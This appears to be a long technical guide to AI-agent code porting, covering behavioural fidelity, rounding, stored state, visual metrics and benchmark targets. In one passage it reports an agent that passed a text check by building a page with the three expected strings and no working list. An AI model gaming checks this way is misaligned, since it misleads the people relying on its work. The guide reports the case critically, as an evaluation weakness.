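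Fixing a wrong tax total is harder to defend. Suppose the invoicing script adds 20% tax to the full price, and the agent believes the law requires tax only on the price after discount. On a €100 order with a €10 discount, the script charges €20 in tax instead of €18. If the agent copies this calculation, customers will keep paying too much. If it changes the calculation, it has to be right about the law, and the new invoices may no longer agree with tax returns or with credit notes for earlier orders. The agent should keep the calculation and report it before the port sends its first real invoice. It can also run both calculations on last year's orders and include the results in the report, so the owner and her accountant can see how many invoices were wrong and by how much.

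A misspelled error message, such as "Cannot opne order file", matters much less. Shen and Bazzi treat fixed messages that ask a user for input as replaceable, but only if the user is a person. A monitoring program may search the log for exactly "Cannot opne" to trigger an alert, and correcting the spelling would stop that alert. The correction would bring little benefit, so the agent should copy the message and mention the misspelling in one line. Sometimes a port can support both spellings. Bun's file-storage client had a property called `checksumAlgorithme`, and version 1.4 added the correct spelling but kept the old one working, hidden from lists of the object's properties.

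### A decision table

These cases suggest that an agent should keep and report quirks and bugs by default, with exceptions for faults that are dangerous or that nobody could want. The choice depends on who relies on the behaviour, how much harm it does, whether anyone intended it, and how easily the owner could reverse a wrong decision.

| Dependents | Harm from keeping it | Evidence of intent | Reversing a mistake | What the agent should do |
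|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known or likely | Little or none | Weak or none | Easy or hard | Keep it and mention it briefly |
| None found | Crashes or hangs | None | Easy | Fix it and list the fix |
| Unknown | Security hole | None | Easy, with a setting | Fix it, provide the setting and tell the owner at once |
| Unknown | Wrong amounts or lost data | Missing or mixed | Hard | Keep it and report it before the first live run |
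| Any | Not a security hole | Clear and up to date | Easy or hard | Keep it and record the reason |

Applied to the order of customers, the leading space and the missing refunds in the invoicing script, it gives these results:

| | (b) Order of customers | (c) " 12" accepted as 12 | (g) Refunds dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | Perhaps a clerk who checks invoices against the order file | Whoever or whatever writes the order file | Perhaps the accounts department, if it issues refunds itself |
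| Harm from keeping it | None | None | Customers pay too much, if it is a bug |
| Evidence of intent | Weak, since Python dictionaries keep this order anyway | Weak, since Python's `int()` ignores the space anyway | Mixed, since one line skips refunds on purpose but no comment explains why |
| Reversing a mistake | Easy | Hard, if an order has gone missing | Hard, once customers have their invoices |
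| Decision | Keep | Keep | Keep, and report before the first live run |

Keeping (b) takes almost no work, because Rust libraries offer tables that preserve insertion order. For (c), the agent has to decide how much of the behavior of Python's `int()` to copy. `int()` also reads "1_2" as 12, because Python allows underscores in numbers. If last year's order files contain no underscores, an underscore in a new file is more likely to be a typing error than part of an order for twelve items. The port can reasonably reject that line with a clear message, and the agent should list this as a difference.

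For (g), the agent should count the refund lines in last year's files and add up their value. The owner could easily overlook a note that the script "skips negative quantities" among other technical remarks. She is more likely to check with the accounts department if the agent tells her that the script left out 41 refunds worth €6,300.

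## How close the output must be: bytes, numbers and appearance

An agent that has decided to keep a behaviour still has to decide how exactly to reproduce it. The strictest standard is identical bytes for a file, identical digits for a calculation and identical pixels for a screen. Most users don't need an exact match, but some do, and the agent can often tell which from how the output is used.

### When identical bytes matter

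Programs often compare files by their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's bytes, and changing a single byte gives a completely different code. Comparing hashes therefore can't distinguish a difference of one space from a missing invoice.

Image files can have different hashes even when their pixels are identical. In *RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents have to build a copy of a running application, on most platforms without seeing its source code. One agent was copying a Windows image-processing program, and all four of the image files it compared had different hashes from the originals. It then decoded the files and compared the pixels. Two resized pictures matched exactly, including a quirk of the original that swaps width and height. Two charts differed in about 3% of their pixels, so only the charts needed more work.

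The port must produce the same bytes as the old program if something compares the bytes of old output with those of new output. Suppose a company keeps a hash of every export and exports the data again years later to prove it hasn't changed. If the port's bytes differ at all, the proof fails. A digital signature also covers exact bytes, so an old signature won't verify if the port recreates the document slightly differently. But if the port signs its own new files, recipients can verify them whatever their bytes are. If the bytes differ, a cache that finds files by their hash will miss all of them at first, which is slow but otherwise harmless.

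A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets the same bytes. This lets outsiders check that nobody tampered with the published program. A port of a build tool must therefore produce the same bytes every time, which rules out timestamps and random ordering, but those bytes don't have to match the old tool's.

Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old console games often require a match with the original too. They write C code, compile it with the compiler the developers used, and compare the result with the contents of the game cartridge. If every byte is the same, they call it a matching decompilation. They can check each function this way without playing the game. But they sometimes have to add odd code, such as a pointless variable, to make the compiler choose the same registers. Kling accepted a similar drawback in the Ladybird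 port. The extra code doesn't help someone who wants to play the game on a modern PC.

An agent can check whether anything needs identical bytes by searching nearby code for hashes, checksums, signatures and file-comparison commands, and the test suite for stored copies of expected output. If it finds none, it should decode the old and new files and compare their contents, because requiring identical bytes would mostly preserve incidental details, such as the version of a compression library.

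### The JSON export

The invoicing script escapes accented letters (property (d)), but reproducing that escaping alone wouldn't make the Rust file identical to the Python one. By default, Python's JSON module puts a space after each comma and colon, while `serde_json` in its compact form doesn't. Python also writes a missing numerical result as `NaN`, which isn't valid JSON, while `serde_json` writes `null`.

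The agent has to find out which of these differences affect the programs that read the file. An old import program that accepts only unaccented characters needs the escapes but probably ignores the spaces. A suitable contract for it would require equal parsed contents and only bytes below 128, the range that holds the unaccented characters. A program that checks the file against a hash from last year needs the spaces too.

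If the agent finds no such program, it should still keep the escapes. Any correct JSON reader will accept them, and the agent may have missed an incorrect reader that needs them. They take only a few lines of Rust, because accented letters in a JSON file can occur only inside text values, so the port can replace them after writing everything else. An emoji is a good test case because it needs two escapes in a row. Copying the spaces too is worthwhile only if something compares the raw bytes.

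### Adding numbers in a different order

Changing the order of an addition can change the result:

```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3   # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)   # 0.6
```

Computers usually store decimal fractions as floating-point numbers, which are accurate to about 16 significant digits, and round the result of each operation. Rounding loses more when the numbers differ greatly in size. Adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 changes nothing, because the computer rounds the result back to the original number. Adding 1 twice therefore still gives 10,000,000,000,000,000, but adding the two 1s together first gives 10,000,000,000,000,002.

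A port can unintentionally change the order of addition, for instance by splitting a long sum between several processors. Functions with the same name may also add differently. Since version 3.12, Python's `sum` has corrected for small rounding errors, so it returns 0.6 for these three numbers. Rust's `sum` adds from left to right and returns 0.6000000000000001, as older versions of Python did. The agent therefore needs to know which version of Python the owner runs.

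For most measurements and statistics, a relative tolerance of one part in a billion is reasonable. When a program adds n positive numbers one after another, the relative error is at most about n × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. For a million numbers, that is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and sums taken in two different orders can differ by up to twice as much. A tolerance of one part in a billion allows for this difference but still catches a missing number of average size, which would change the sum by one part in a million.

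Results near zero also need an absolute tolerance. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) - 0.3` gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and `0.1 + (0.2 - 0.3)` gives about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The right answer is zero and both errors are harmless, but one result is twice the other, so a check that used only a small relative tolerance would treat them as different.

A tolerance on the numbers isn't enough if the program makes a decision based on them. Suppose a shop charges extra postage for parcels over 0.6 kg, and a customer orders items weighing 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 kg. Adding the weights in one order gives a total just above the limit and adding them in another gives exactly 0.6, so the customer pays extra in one version of the program and not in the other. The agent should look for places where the code rounds, compares a calculated number with a limit or checks whether two numbers are equal, and then test values on both sides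 of each boundary.

### Rounding to the cent

Rounding is the subject of property (a). Python rounds 0.125 to 0.12, and Rust code that multiplies by 100 first gives 0.13. An agent might also replace the floating-point numbers with an exact decimal type, which is usually good practice for money, but this can change the results too:

| Amount | Python's `round` | Rust, after multiplying by 100 | Exact decimals, ties to even | Exact decimals, ties up |
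|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 2.675 | 2.67 | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 1.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

No two columns agree on all three amounts. Python's ties-to-even rule doesn't fully explain its column, because the stored value of 2.675 is slightly too low to be a tie. Of the 100 possible endings from .005 to .995, a computer can store only .125, .375, .625 and .875 exactly. For the other 96, the result depends on whether the stored number is slightly too high or too low.

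The differences are small but not rare. If the third decimal of the unrounded totals is equally likely to be any digit, about 1,000 of 10,000 invoices end in a half cent. Python rounds roughly half of those down. A port that rounded them all up would raise about 500 invoices by one cent each, €5 in total. Even if the owner doesn't care about €5, an accounting program that matches payments to invoices may reject a payment that is a cent short.

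The tolerance for invoice totals should therefore be zero cents. One way to do this in Rust is to format the number as text with two decimal places. This formatting rounds from the exact stored number and sends ties to even, so it gives 0.12 and 2.67 as Python does. The agent should also preserve the order of the additions and multiplications before the rounding. If the owner's accountant would prefer exact decimals, switching to them would change the program's behaviour, and the agent can list which of last year's invoices the switch would affect.

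### Decimal arithmetic in COBOL

Banks and governments still run many of their accounts on COBOL, a language from 1959. COBOL programs usually calculate money in exact decimals with a fixed number of digits. For instance, the declaration `PIC 9(5)V99` describes a field with five digits before the decimal point and two after. An agent that translates such a field into an ordinary floating-point number introduces rounding errors that the original program didn't have.

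Using a decimal type in the new language solves only part of the problem. When a COBOL program stores a result in a field with too few decimal places, it drops the extra digits unless the programmer wrote `ROUNDED`. A tax of 7.5% on €19.99 is €1.49925. COBOL stores this as 1.49, while a port that rounds gets 1.50. If the two methods differ by a cent on half of a bank's one million accounts, the total difference is €5,000 per run.

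COBOL can also drop digits in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a program on an IBM mainframe uses only whole-number inputs, divides 1 by 3, multiplies by 3 and stores the result in a field with two decimal places. IBM's compiler keeps only two decimal places after the division, so the program calculates 0.33 × 3 and stores 0.99. A modern decimal type keeps many more digits and gives 1.00 after rounding. If the program doesn't check for overflow, an amount too large for its field can lose its leading digit, turning €100,000.99 into €0.99.

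The agent therefore has to copy each field's size and the points where the program drops digits. It should compare every stored amount, not just the final totals, with zero tolerance, because later steps use the stored amounts and small opposite errors can cancel out in a total. The lost leading digit, however, is a bug that can lose real money, so the agent should report it before the first live run.

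### When no port can match the digits: climate models

In some programs, tiny differences grow until the outputs' digits no longer match. Scientists move the Community Earth System Model, which simulates the world's climate, between supercomputers and compilers. Each move can change the order of some additions, which slightly changes the results. If a difference of one part in 10¹⁴ doubled every two simulated days, it would be as large as the numbers themselves after about three months. Two correct versions will then predict different weather for any given day, as two runs of the same version do if their starting temperatures differ slightly.

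Scientists used to check a port by running simulations of several hundred years and having experts examine the results, which was slow and partly subjective. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced this with a statistical test. It works as follows:

1. Run the trusted version 151 times for one simulated year, changing the starting temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ each time. This set of runs is the ensemble.
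2. For each run, calculate the global yearly average of about 120 variables, such as temperature and cloud cover.
3. Combine the variables into 50 independent scores, using principal component analysis. This step is necessary because many variables rise and fall together, and a single error would otherwise count several times.
4. Run the port three times, calculate the same 50 scores, and mark each score that is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average.
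5. Fail the port if at least three of the scores are outside that range in at least two of the three runs.

The last rule allows for chance. A normally distributed score falls outside two standard deviations about 4.6% of the time, so even a correct run will have two or three of its 50 scores outside. The same three scores are much less likely to fall outside again in another run. Baker and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at about 0.5%.

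A pass means only that the test found no difference in these averages. An error that warms one region and cools another by the same amount could leave the global averages unchanged. Baker and colleagues later developed a version of the test for the ocean, which changes slowly and unevenly. That version compares individual points on the map.

The test also depends on which runs are in the ensemble, because harmless changes will fail if the runs vary too little. *Towards Characterizing the Variability of Statistically Consistent Community Earth System Model Simulations* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposed an ensemble that also reflects acceptable differences between compilers. *Nine Time Steps* (Milroy and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed by comparing the models after only nine steps of the simulation, before the differences have fully spread. That version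 can also detect some small-scale events.

An agent can use this method for any program whose correct runs differ, such as a simulation that uses random numbers. It should first measure how much the reference varies between its own runs, since a port can't reasonably be expected to vary less. The method would be useless for invoices, because every customer's total must be right, not just the average. Some scientists also need identical digits, for instance to reproduce a published run.

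### Measuring appearance

Even a perfect copy of a screen may not match the original pixel for pixel, because operating systems smooth the edges of letters differently. Testers therefore compare appearance using several kinds of measure, each of which misses something.

**Pixel difference** compares the colours at each position and counts how many are close enough. In one of Bai and colleagues' cases, GPT-6 Astra was copying an Android step-counting app. The agent treated a pixel as matching if its red, green and blue values were each within 8 of the original's, on a scale from 0 to 255. On the summary card, 98.66% of the pixels matched, although the "Steps" label was in the wrong place and part of the card was three pixels off vertically. The remaining 1.34%, about 7,400 pixels, is enough for a line of text. After the agent corrected the positions, 99.85% matched.

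Most of a typical screen is background, so a high percentage of matching pixels can hide an obvious mistake. The percentage can also be low when a person would hardly notice the difference. For example, if a page has black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it by one pixel across the stripes makes every pixel in them wrong.

**Structural similarity** compares small patches of the two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern. For patches x and y, it is

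SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² measures how much the brightness varies within it, and σₓᵧ measures how far the two patches vary together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. If a plain grey background changes from brightness 100 to 110, every pixel is outside a tolerance of 8, but the structural similarity is still about 0.995. The measure is therefore useful when slight changes in shade don't matter. It usually covers only brightness, so the score can stay the same when a green button becomes an equally bright red one, and a single wrong digit barely lowers it.

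*Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds working copies of healthcare applications from screen recordings, for use in testing agents. The paper scores the copies by averaging structural similarity, difference in colour, and overlap between the areas that contain something. On one application, the system's copies scored 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.45 for copies that Claude Code made without it. The average can hide a serious fault in one component. For example, a copy with perfect structure and overlap but a colour score of 0.4 would get 0.8.

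**Text match** uses software that reads text from images. Maheshwari and colleagues paired the lines of text on the two screens and scored each pair by how similar the words were and how close together the lines appeared. Missing and extra lines lowered the score. Their system's copies scored 0.75 to 0.88 on the three applications, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for Claude Code alone. The system had an advantage on this measure because it gave its building agents the text that the same kind of software had read from the recordings.

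A missing picture doesn't affect this measure, and a wrong amount lowers the score only as much as a small spelling mistake would. "€1,350.00" differs from "€1,250.00" in one character out of nine, so the two are 89% similar. An agent with access to the old program can often read the text directly from the interface and require an exact match. But matching text doesn't show that a page works. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a test that looked for three fixed pieces of text on a to-do list page. The agent built a page with those three texts and no working list.

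**Scoring by a vision model** uses separate statements about the screen, such as "the pie chart has three slices labelled 50%, 30% and 20%", and a model that can read images judges whether each is true. Bai and colleagues used this method alongside tests that operate the program and read its text and settings. Two copies of the Android app ConnectYou scored about the same on the operating tests (41.9% and 40.7%), but 61.3% and 45.2% on the visual statements. The visually weaker copy lacked a warning icon and a large illustration, and its spacing was different. GLM-5.3, the model that made it, couldn't see images and had worked from text descriptions of the screen.

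A copy can also look right but not work. One copy of a battery app passed every visual statement but only 55.1% of the operating tests. A vision model judges the screens that someone chose to capture, and a screenshot can't show what a button does. In *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop's product list that looks exactly like the design, but clicking a product opens nothing. Among tests where the starting button or link was present and usable, 33.3% still failed with their own system and 44.2% with the best alternative.

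For an ordinary port with a screen, an agent could require exact wording, colours within a few levels, and positions within a few pixels. It could compare the screen region by region so that the background doesn't hide mistakes. Appearance matters more to some users. If the company posts its invoices in window envelopes, the address has to stay within a few millimetres of its old position. If a robot clicks at fixed coordinates, every button has to stay where it was. Stored screenshots in the test suite are another sign that someone checks appearance closely.

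### A screenshot as a specification or as an example

A user who attaches a screenshot may want the agent to reproduce all of it or only borrow from it. If the owner of the invoicing script attaches her current invoice, the agent should treat it as a specification and keep the layout, colours and wording unless she asks for a change. If she attaches another company's invoice because she likes it, the agent should treat it as a style example and leave out that company's name and payment terms.

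Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RefCraft*, tested how well agents handle style examples. Each of their 300 tasks asks for a new web page and supplies screenshots of one to five existing ones. The researchers expect no aspect of a screenshot to carry over automatically. They consider six aspects separately: layout, colours, typography, components such as buttons, interaction, and overall visual character. For each one, a task sets one of five requirements:

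- **Copy:** follow the screenshot closely.
- **Adapt:** keep some of its characteristics and change others to suit the new page.
- **Invert:** deliberately avoid what it shows.
- **Specify:** follow a written instruction, such as a particular shade of blue, and not the screenshot.
- **Ignore:** do whatever seems best.

Visual similarity can't measure success on these tasks, because a page that closely resembles the screenshot fails if the user asked for a different layout. Wang and colleagues instead split each request into separate points. They check some with browser measurements and the rest with a vision model. A task's score is the lowest of three figures: the average over all points, how well the page's essential functions work, and how well it uses the screenshots as requested. GPT-6 Astra scored 52.1 out of 100, the highest of nine models, and 17.3 without the screenshots.

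Averaged across the models, agents scored 92.4 on colours, 83.1 on layout and 82.2 on components, but 76.1 on typography, 58.8 on overall character and 43.6 on interaction. They scored lower on adapting something (75.5) than on copying it (82.4). They scored 98.9 on avoiding something, but this is less impressive than it looks because almost any light page avoids a dark colour scheme.

The scores for overall character are also less certain than those for colours. Ten web developers checked 100 of the pages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the automatic scores agreed with the developers' at 0.72 for visual attributes and 0.47 for style. The developers also agreed less with one another about style. Asking a model for one overall rating seems even worse, because it gave scores 42.3 points higher on the same pages. Part of that gap comes from the stricter rule of taking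 the lowest figure, but a polished page can easily distract a judge from a missing function.

Fawcett tested screenshots as specifications by having an agent rebuild small applications from them and from descriptions of the interface, without the source code. The screenshots conveyed colours and typography reliably but layout inconsistently. Telling the agent to follow the screenshot's styling improved some parts of the layout, though a staggered grid was wrong with or without that instruction. These are exploratory results from one run per condition, and Fawcett admits to initially mixing up the original and the rebuild when comparing them by eye. Fawcett has since corrected several other claims in the report, but not these. In RefCraft, where every request stated what to take from each screenshot, layout was one of the stronger aspects, which fits the finding that explicit instructions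 help.

A screenshot used as a specification can also show something temporary. One of Fawcett's applications had a counter that ran from 0 to 12,400 when the page opened. The screenshot was taken when the counter showed "104+", and the agent wrote "104+" into the new page as permanent text. With a better capture method, an agent later reproduced the two animations declared in the style sheet, but it still wrote 12,400 as fixed text instead of making the number count up. An agent that can run the old program should watch the screen for a few seconds, or take several screenshots, before it treats anything on the screen as fixed.

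A picture of the program the agent is porting is usually a specification, and a picture of anything else is probably an example. If the owner writes "something like this, but in our blue" under a picture of another company's invoice, the agent can adapt the layout, use the owner's blue, and take all the wording from the old script.

### The summary table

Property (e), the summary table with aligned columns, is text, so the agent can compare it exactly without a screenshot. The agent should keep the table character for character, because the same Rust code can then serve both a clerk who reads the table and a script that cuts its lines at fixed positions.

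Most of this is easy, because Python and Rust both pad text to a given width by counting characters. The amounts are harder, because Python has a standard formatting option that writes 1234.5 as `1,234.50`, but Rust's standard library has no option for the comma. If the agent leaves the comma out and pads the number to the same width, the column still lines up and a test with small amounts will pass, but the script that reads the table may fail on the first total of 1,000 or more. The agent should therefore test the table with a total that large, a customer name longer than its column and a name with an accent.

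## What the output does not show: stored data, internal state, code structure and speed

Comparing the output of one run won't reveal some faults in a port. The port can print the right table and write the right files but leave a database that the next run can't use. It can also be slower than the original, less secure, or so hard to read that developers avoid changing it.

### Stored state is delayed output

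A run of the reference R takes an input x and the stored state s, and produces an output y and a new state. Two runs in a row look like this:

(y₁, s₁) = R(x₁, s₀)

(y₂, s₂) = R(x₂, s₁)

A tester who compares only the first run's output, y₁, won't notice a mistake in the state that run leaves behind, s₁. But the second run reads s₁, so the mistake can appear in y₂, perhaps a month later. Any state that later runs use is therefore delayed output, and the port has to preserve it.

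Suppose an agent moves a web shop to a new framework. The old shop stored each password as a hash, and the new framework calculates hashes differently. Every page looks right, and a test customer who registers in the new shop can log in. But existing customers can't, because the hashes the new framework calculates from their passwords don't match the stored ones. Losing the old sessions, the records that keep visitors logged in, is less serious, because visitors only have to log in again and may find an empty basket.

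A program calculates random numbers from a stored state that changes with each draw, so the same starting value, or seed, always gives the same sequence. Python's standard generator and the usual one in Rust's `rand` library use different algorithms, so seed 42 gives different numbers in each. This doesn't matter if the program only shuffles advertisements, but it does if a company used the seed to pick invoices for an audit and must be able to pick the same ones again. If the old Python program saved its generator's state partway through a sequence, the Rust port needs Python's algorithm and all 624 numbers in that state to continue the sequence.

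Some developers include state in their definition of equivalence. Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, counts two versions of a function as equivalent if they produce the same output and make the same changes to state. Alves and colleagues applied the same idea to whole features by comparing databases in the VB6 study.

### The cache file

The invoicing script's cache file, property (f), may be state of this kind. The agent can find out by running the old script on copies of two consecutive order files, then repeating the test with the cache deleted after the first file.

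If the invoices are identical and only the running time differs, the cache is disposable. The port can use its own format and start with an empty file, but it should give the file a new name. Otherwise either version might crash on the other's data or misread it. A new name also lets the owner go back to the Python script if she is unhappy with the port.

If the invoice numbers restart from 1 without the file, the file is a business record, even if it is called a cache, and the port must read it. If both versions are to run for a month, each must also read what the other writes, or both may issue invoice 5,017. Letting only one version issue real invoices is simpler. If the test leaves any doubt, the agent should import the old file, since an unnecessary import adds a few lines of code, while a lost invoice number can lead to a dispute with the tax office.

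### Emulators and hidden state

An emulator is a program that imitates a machine, such as an old games console, so that the machine's software can run on a modern computer. Its authors have to decide how much of the hardware's hidden state to reproduce. mGBA's *emulation accuracy* (2017), an article by the developer of a Game Boy Advance emulator, explains several levels:

- **Cycle accuracy:** every component does everything at the correct time relative to all the others. The unit is the clock cycle, and the Game Boy Advance has about 16 million of them per second.
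- **Cycle-count accuracy:** each operation takes the correct number of cycles but runs to completion before anything else happens, so operations may not overlap as they should.
- **High-level emulation:** new code replaces a whole component and has the same visible effect, without imitating the component's own instructions.

Suppose a processor takes two cycles for each operation, while the graphics chip draws one pixel per cycle. If an operation writes a new colour to memory in its second cycle, the real machine draws the first pixel in the old colour. An emulator that finishes the whole operation before drawing may use the new colour for both pixels.

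Most players would never notice an emulator's inaccuracies. ZSNES, an emulator of the Super Nintendo (SNES), was very inaccurate, but according to mGBA a large part of its audience considered it good enough for years. An article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator* reports that a 25 MHz computer could run these games in the 1990s, while an accurate emulator may need up to 3 GHz, 120 times as much. The excerpt also describes an opening animation that finishes too early in ZSNES because the emulated processor runs over 40% too fast.

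People who make tool-assisted speedruns need a much more accurate emulator. They record a list of button presses, timed to the frame, that completes a game as fast as possible. If the emulator is one frame out, an enemy may move differently, and the remaining presses then no longer work. The internal error becomes visible only later, like a mistake in a stored file.

Programmers writing new games for an old console may need an emulator to reproduce timing that no existing game relies on. The SNES takes several steps to multiply or divide, and a program that reads the result too early gets a useless number. The developer of the emulator bsnes, writing on near.sh, knew of no commercial game that relies on this delay, but added it to the emulator anyway. Without it, a programmer could write a game that worked on the emulator and failed on the console.

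Hobbyists have also found ways to make hidden state visible. NESdev's *Emulator tests* lists small programs for checking emulators of the older NES console, including one that tests "dummy reads", where the processor reads memory without needing the value. Some emulators let users choose between accuracy and speed. For example, bsnes comes in accuracy, balanced and performance versions, according to *Nintendo*, a documentation page for the emulator.

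For most business software, the port has to match the reference wherever data leaves the program or is written to disk, but the values in between can differ. Exact internal state is worth preserving if someone will resume a half-finished run, replay recorded inputs, or compare the two programs step by step to find a fault.

### Transcribed or idiomatic code

Code is idiomatic if it looks like what experienced programmers in that language would write. An agent can write idiomatic code, or it can transcribe the original line by line and keep its files, functions and names.

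For TypeScript 7.0, released in July 2026, Microsoft moved the TypeScript compiler to Go by transcribing the existing code. In Microsoft's *Watch TypeScript creator Anders Hejlsberg on The Peterman Pod*, Hejlsberg explains that a compiler written from scratch would have given different errors and behaved differently in certain situations, and users depend on the old behaviour. The new compiler typically completes full builds 8 to 12 times as fast. The team rejected Rust partly because it wanted to keep the old compiler's structure, which includes many circular data structures that Rust's ownership rules make difficult.

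Transcription also lets a reviewer put the two files side by side and look for differences. TypeScript's *Why a port instead of a rewrite?* adds that the port keeps the original's algorithms, so its running time grows with input size in the same way. Ryan Cavanaugh of the TypeScript team, quoted in Willison (2025), says that programmers can easily carry changes from one codebase to the other. This helps only while both versions are in use. Ladybird's developers still need to carry changes across because Kling plans to keep developing the engine in C++ while Rust replaces it part by part. However, Ladybird (2026) reports that the Rust code is already on by default on every platform.

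A transcription can carry over the old language's problems. For example, c2rust converts C to Rust automatically, and Sartakov describes its output as C code in Rust syntax. The functions in that output are `unsafe`, which removes much of the usual reason for choosing Rust.

Copying the structure can even create a bug. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, give an example involving `alloca`, a C function that reserves memory until the surrounding function ends. c2rust put a Rust list in the same place, inside an `if` block. Simplified, the result was:

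```rust
if ready {
    let mut buffer = vec![0; 10];
    data = buffer.as_mut_ptr();
}            // Rust frees the buffer here
*data = 5;   // the program still uses it
```

The Rust version matches the C version line by line, but it writes to memory it has already freed. A recent release of c2rust fixes this case.

The right structure depends mostly on who will change the code next. A transcription suited Bun's team because they knew the Zig code, but a newly hired Rust programmer would gain nothing from keeping the structure of the Python invoicing script.

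### Port first, tidy later

An agent can also transcribe first and make the code idiomatic afterwards. *SACTOR* (2025), which translates C to Rust, first writes a version of each piece of code that keeps the meaning of the C but may use unsafe code and C's standard library. It then rewrites that version in idiomatic Rust.

Sartakov tried the approach on iodine, a program of about 12,500 lines that sends internet traffic through the domain name system (DNS). c2rust produced a working Rust version, and a language model then rewrote its 168 functions, starting with those that call no others. After each change, the program had to compile and carry real traffic for at least 30 seconds. If it failed, the agent ran the old and new functions on the same inputs and looked for where their behaviour diverged.

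The hardest part was the 37 global variables, which any part of the program could read or change. Idiomatic Rust protects the more complicated ones with locks, so that only one part can use them at a time. With three locks added at once, the program compiled and the tunnel connected, but no data passed through it because parts of the program were waiting for one another's locks. Adding the locks one at a time, with a test after each, exposed two faults of this kind.

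The work took 37 developer-hours over four days and produced about 10,300 lines of Rust. Sartakov counted 57% fewer C-style memory operations, and most of those that remained were where the program exchanges data with the operating system. This is only one program, with a person directing the agent, and nobody ported iodine in a single step for comparison. Still, the order of work has a clear benefit, because at every stage the developer has a running program that was correct a few minutes ago.

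*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) describes a system, Rustine, that works in the reverse order. It tidies the C before translating it, for example by replacing a pointer that moves through memory with a fixed starting point and a counter. Both methods change the structure and the language in separate steps, which makes it easier to tell which change caused a fault. But if the tidying comes last, it may never get done once the port works.

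### Krieger's redesign

In its migration guide, Anthropic treats Sumner's transcription and Krieger's redesign as separate routes. The rulebook for a redesign is a design document rather than a set of lookup tables.

The routes also need different trials. For Bun, one agent translated three files by the rulebook, another translated the same files "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third turned the differences into new rules. This comparison works only if two translations of a file correspond line by line. In a redesign they don't, so reviewing agents check the design document for flaws, and then the team does a complete migration that it expects to throw away.

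Krieger ran the whole migration three times, revising the rules and discarding the code after each of the first two runs. Hundreds of agents produced 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Much of the difficulty came from what Python leaves unwritten. A Python function accepts any object that has the methods it calls, while TypeScript needs a declaration of what the object must provide. Somebody therefore has to read the whole codebase to find out which objects reach each function. Sumner listed such gaps before translating, and Krieger audited the code for them afterwards.

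He required every command's output to match the Python version's but allowed the internal structure to change. Build time also had to fall, because building for all platforms had added 30 minutes to every release. A port that matched every command but still took half an hour to build would have failed. The port cut that time, starts six times as fast, and let the team retire a separate deployment system.

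The guide doesn't show which route is better. Sumner and Krieger ported different programs between different languages for different reasons, and Anthropic chose both as success stories.

### A benchmark score as the target

Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used an even looser target, the port's score on public benchmarks for coding agents. They moved Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, from Rust to Python so they could experiment faster, use Python's AI libraries and attract more contributors. A language model translated the program module by module into idiomatic Python. About 648,000 lines of Rust became 41,000 lines of Python by one count in the paper and nearly 53,000 by another. They then ran both versions on the benchmarks and fixed whatever lowered the port's score.

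Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks, has 80 tasks, such as compiling an operating system kernel. The port first scored 0%, although it passed 2,621 unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code), because the adapter connecting it to the benchmark bypassed most of the agent. With the full agent running, it scored 31.3%. Fixing how the port described its tools to the model's server raised the score to 35%. Wang and Sengupta then raised it to 45% by adding a missing search program and stopping the port's installation from interfering with Python packages that some tasks needed.

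After a further fix, the port scored 42.5% in a complete rerun, compared with 47.5% for the Rust original. On 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs, the port scored 73.8% and the original 70.0%. Both versions used the model GPT-5.4.

These scores are close, but the two versions often solved different Terminal-Bench tasks:

| | Python solved it | Python failed |
|---|---|---|
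| Rust solved it | 25 | 13 |
| Rust failed | 9 | 33 |

The two versions had different results on 22 of the 80 tasks. Some of those differences are due to chance, since a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Running the Rust version twice would have shown how much disagreement to expect from chance. The difference in scores is too small to mean much, because a score near 45% on 80 tasks has a standard error of about 5.6 points. Even identical scores would not show that the versions solve the same tasks, since two agents could each solve 40 tasks with none in common.

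A target like this leaves much of the port unconstrained. Both versions ran the benchmark with full access to the system, which switches off the restrictions on what an agent's commands may do, so a port with broken restrictions would have scored the same. Each task also starts in a fresh environment, so the score doesn't depend on whether the port can open conversations that the Rust version saved. Wang and Sengupta separately tested some of what the score doesn't measure, with 175 tests for the restrictions and others that compare screen output and messages with the original's.

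A score also rewards both fidelity and improvement. The port recovers from four kinds of server error that the original doesn't handle, and it has 30 extra features, many of them on by default. A "strict parity" mode turns off the extra features but not the error recovery. These additions help someone who wants a capable coding agent in Python, but an equal score is very weak evidence that the port will work for someone whose scripts depend on how Codex CLI behaves.

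### Speed and memory

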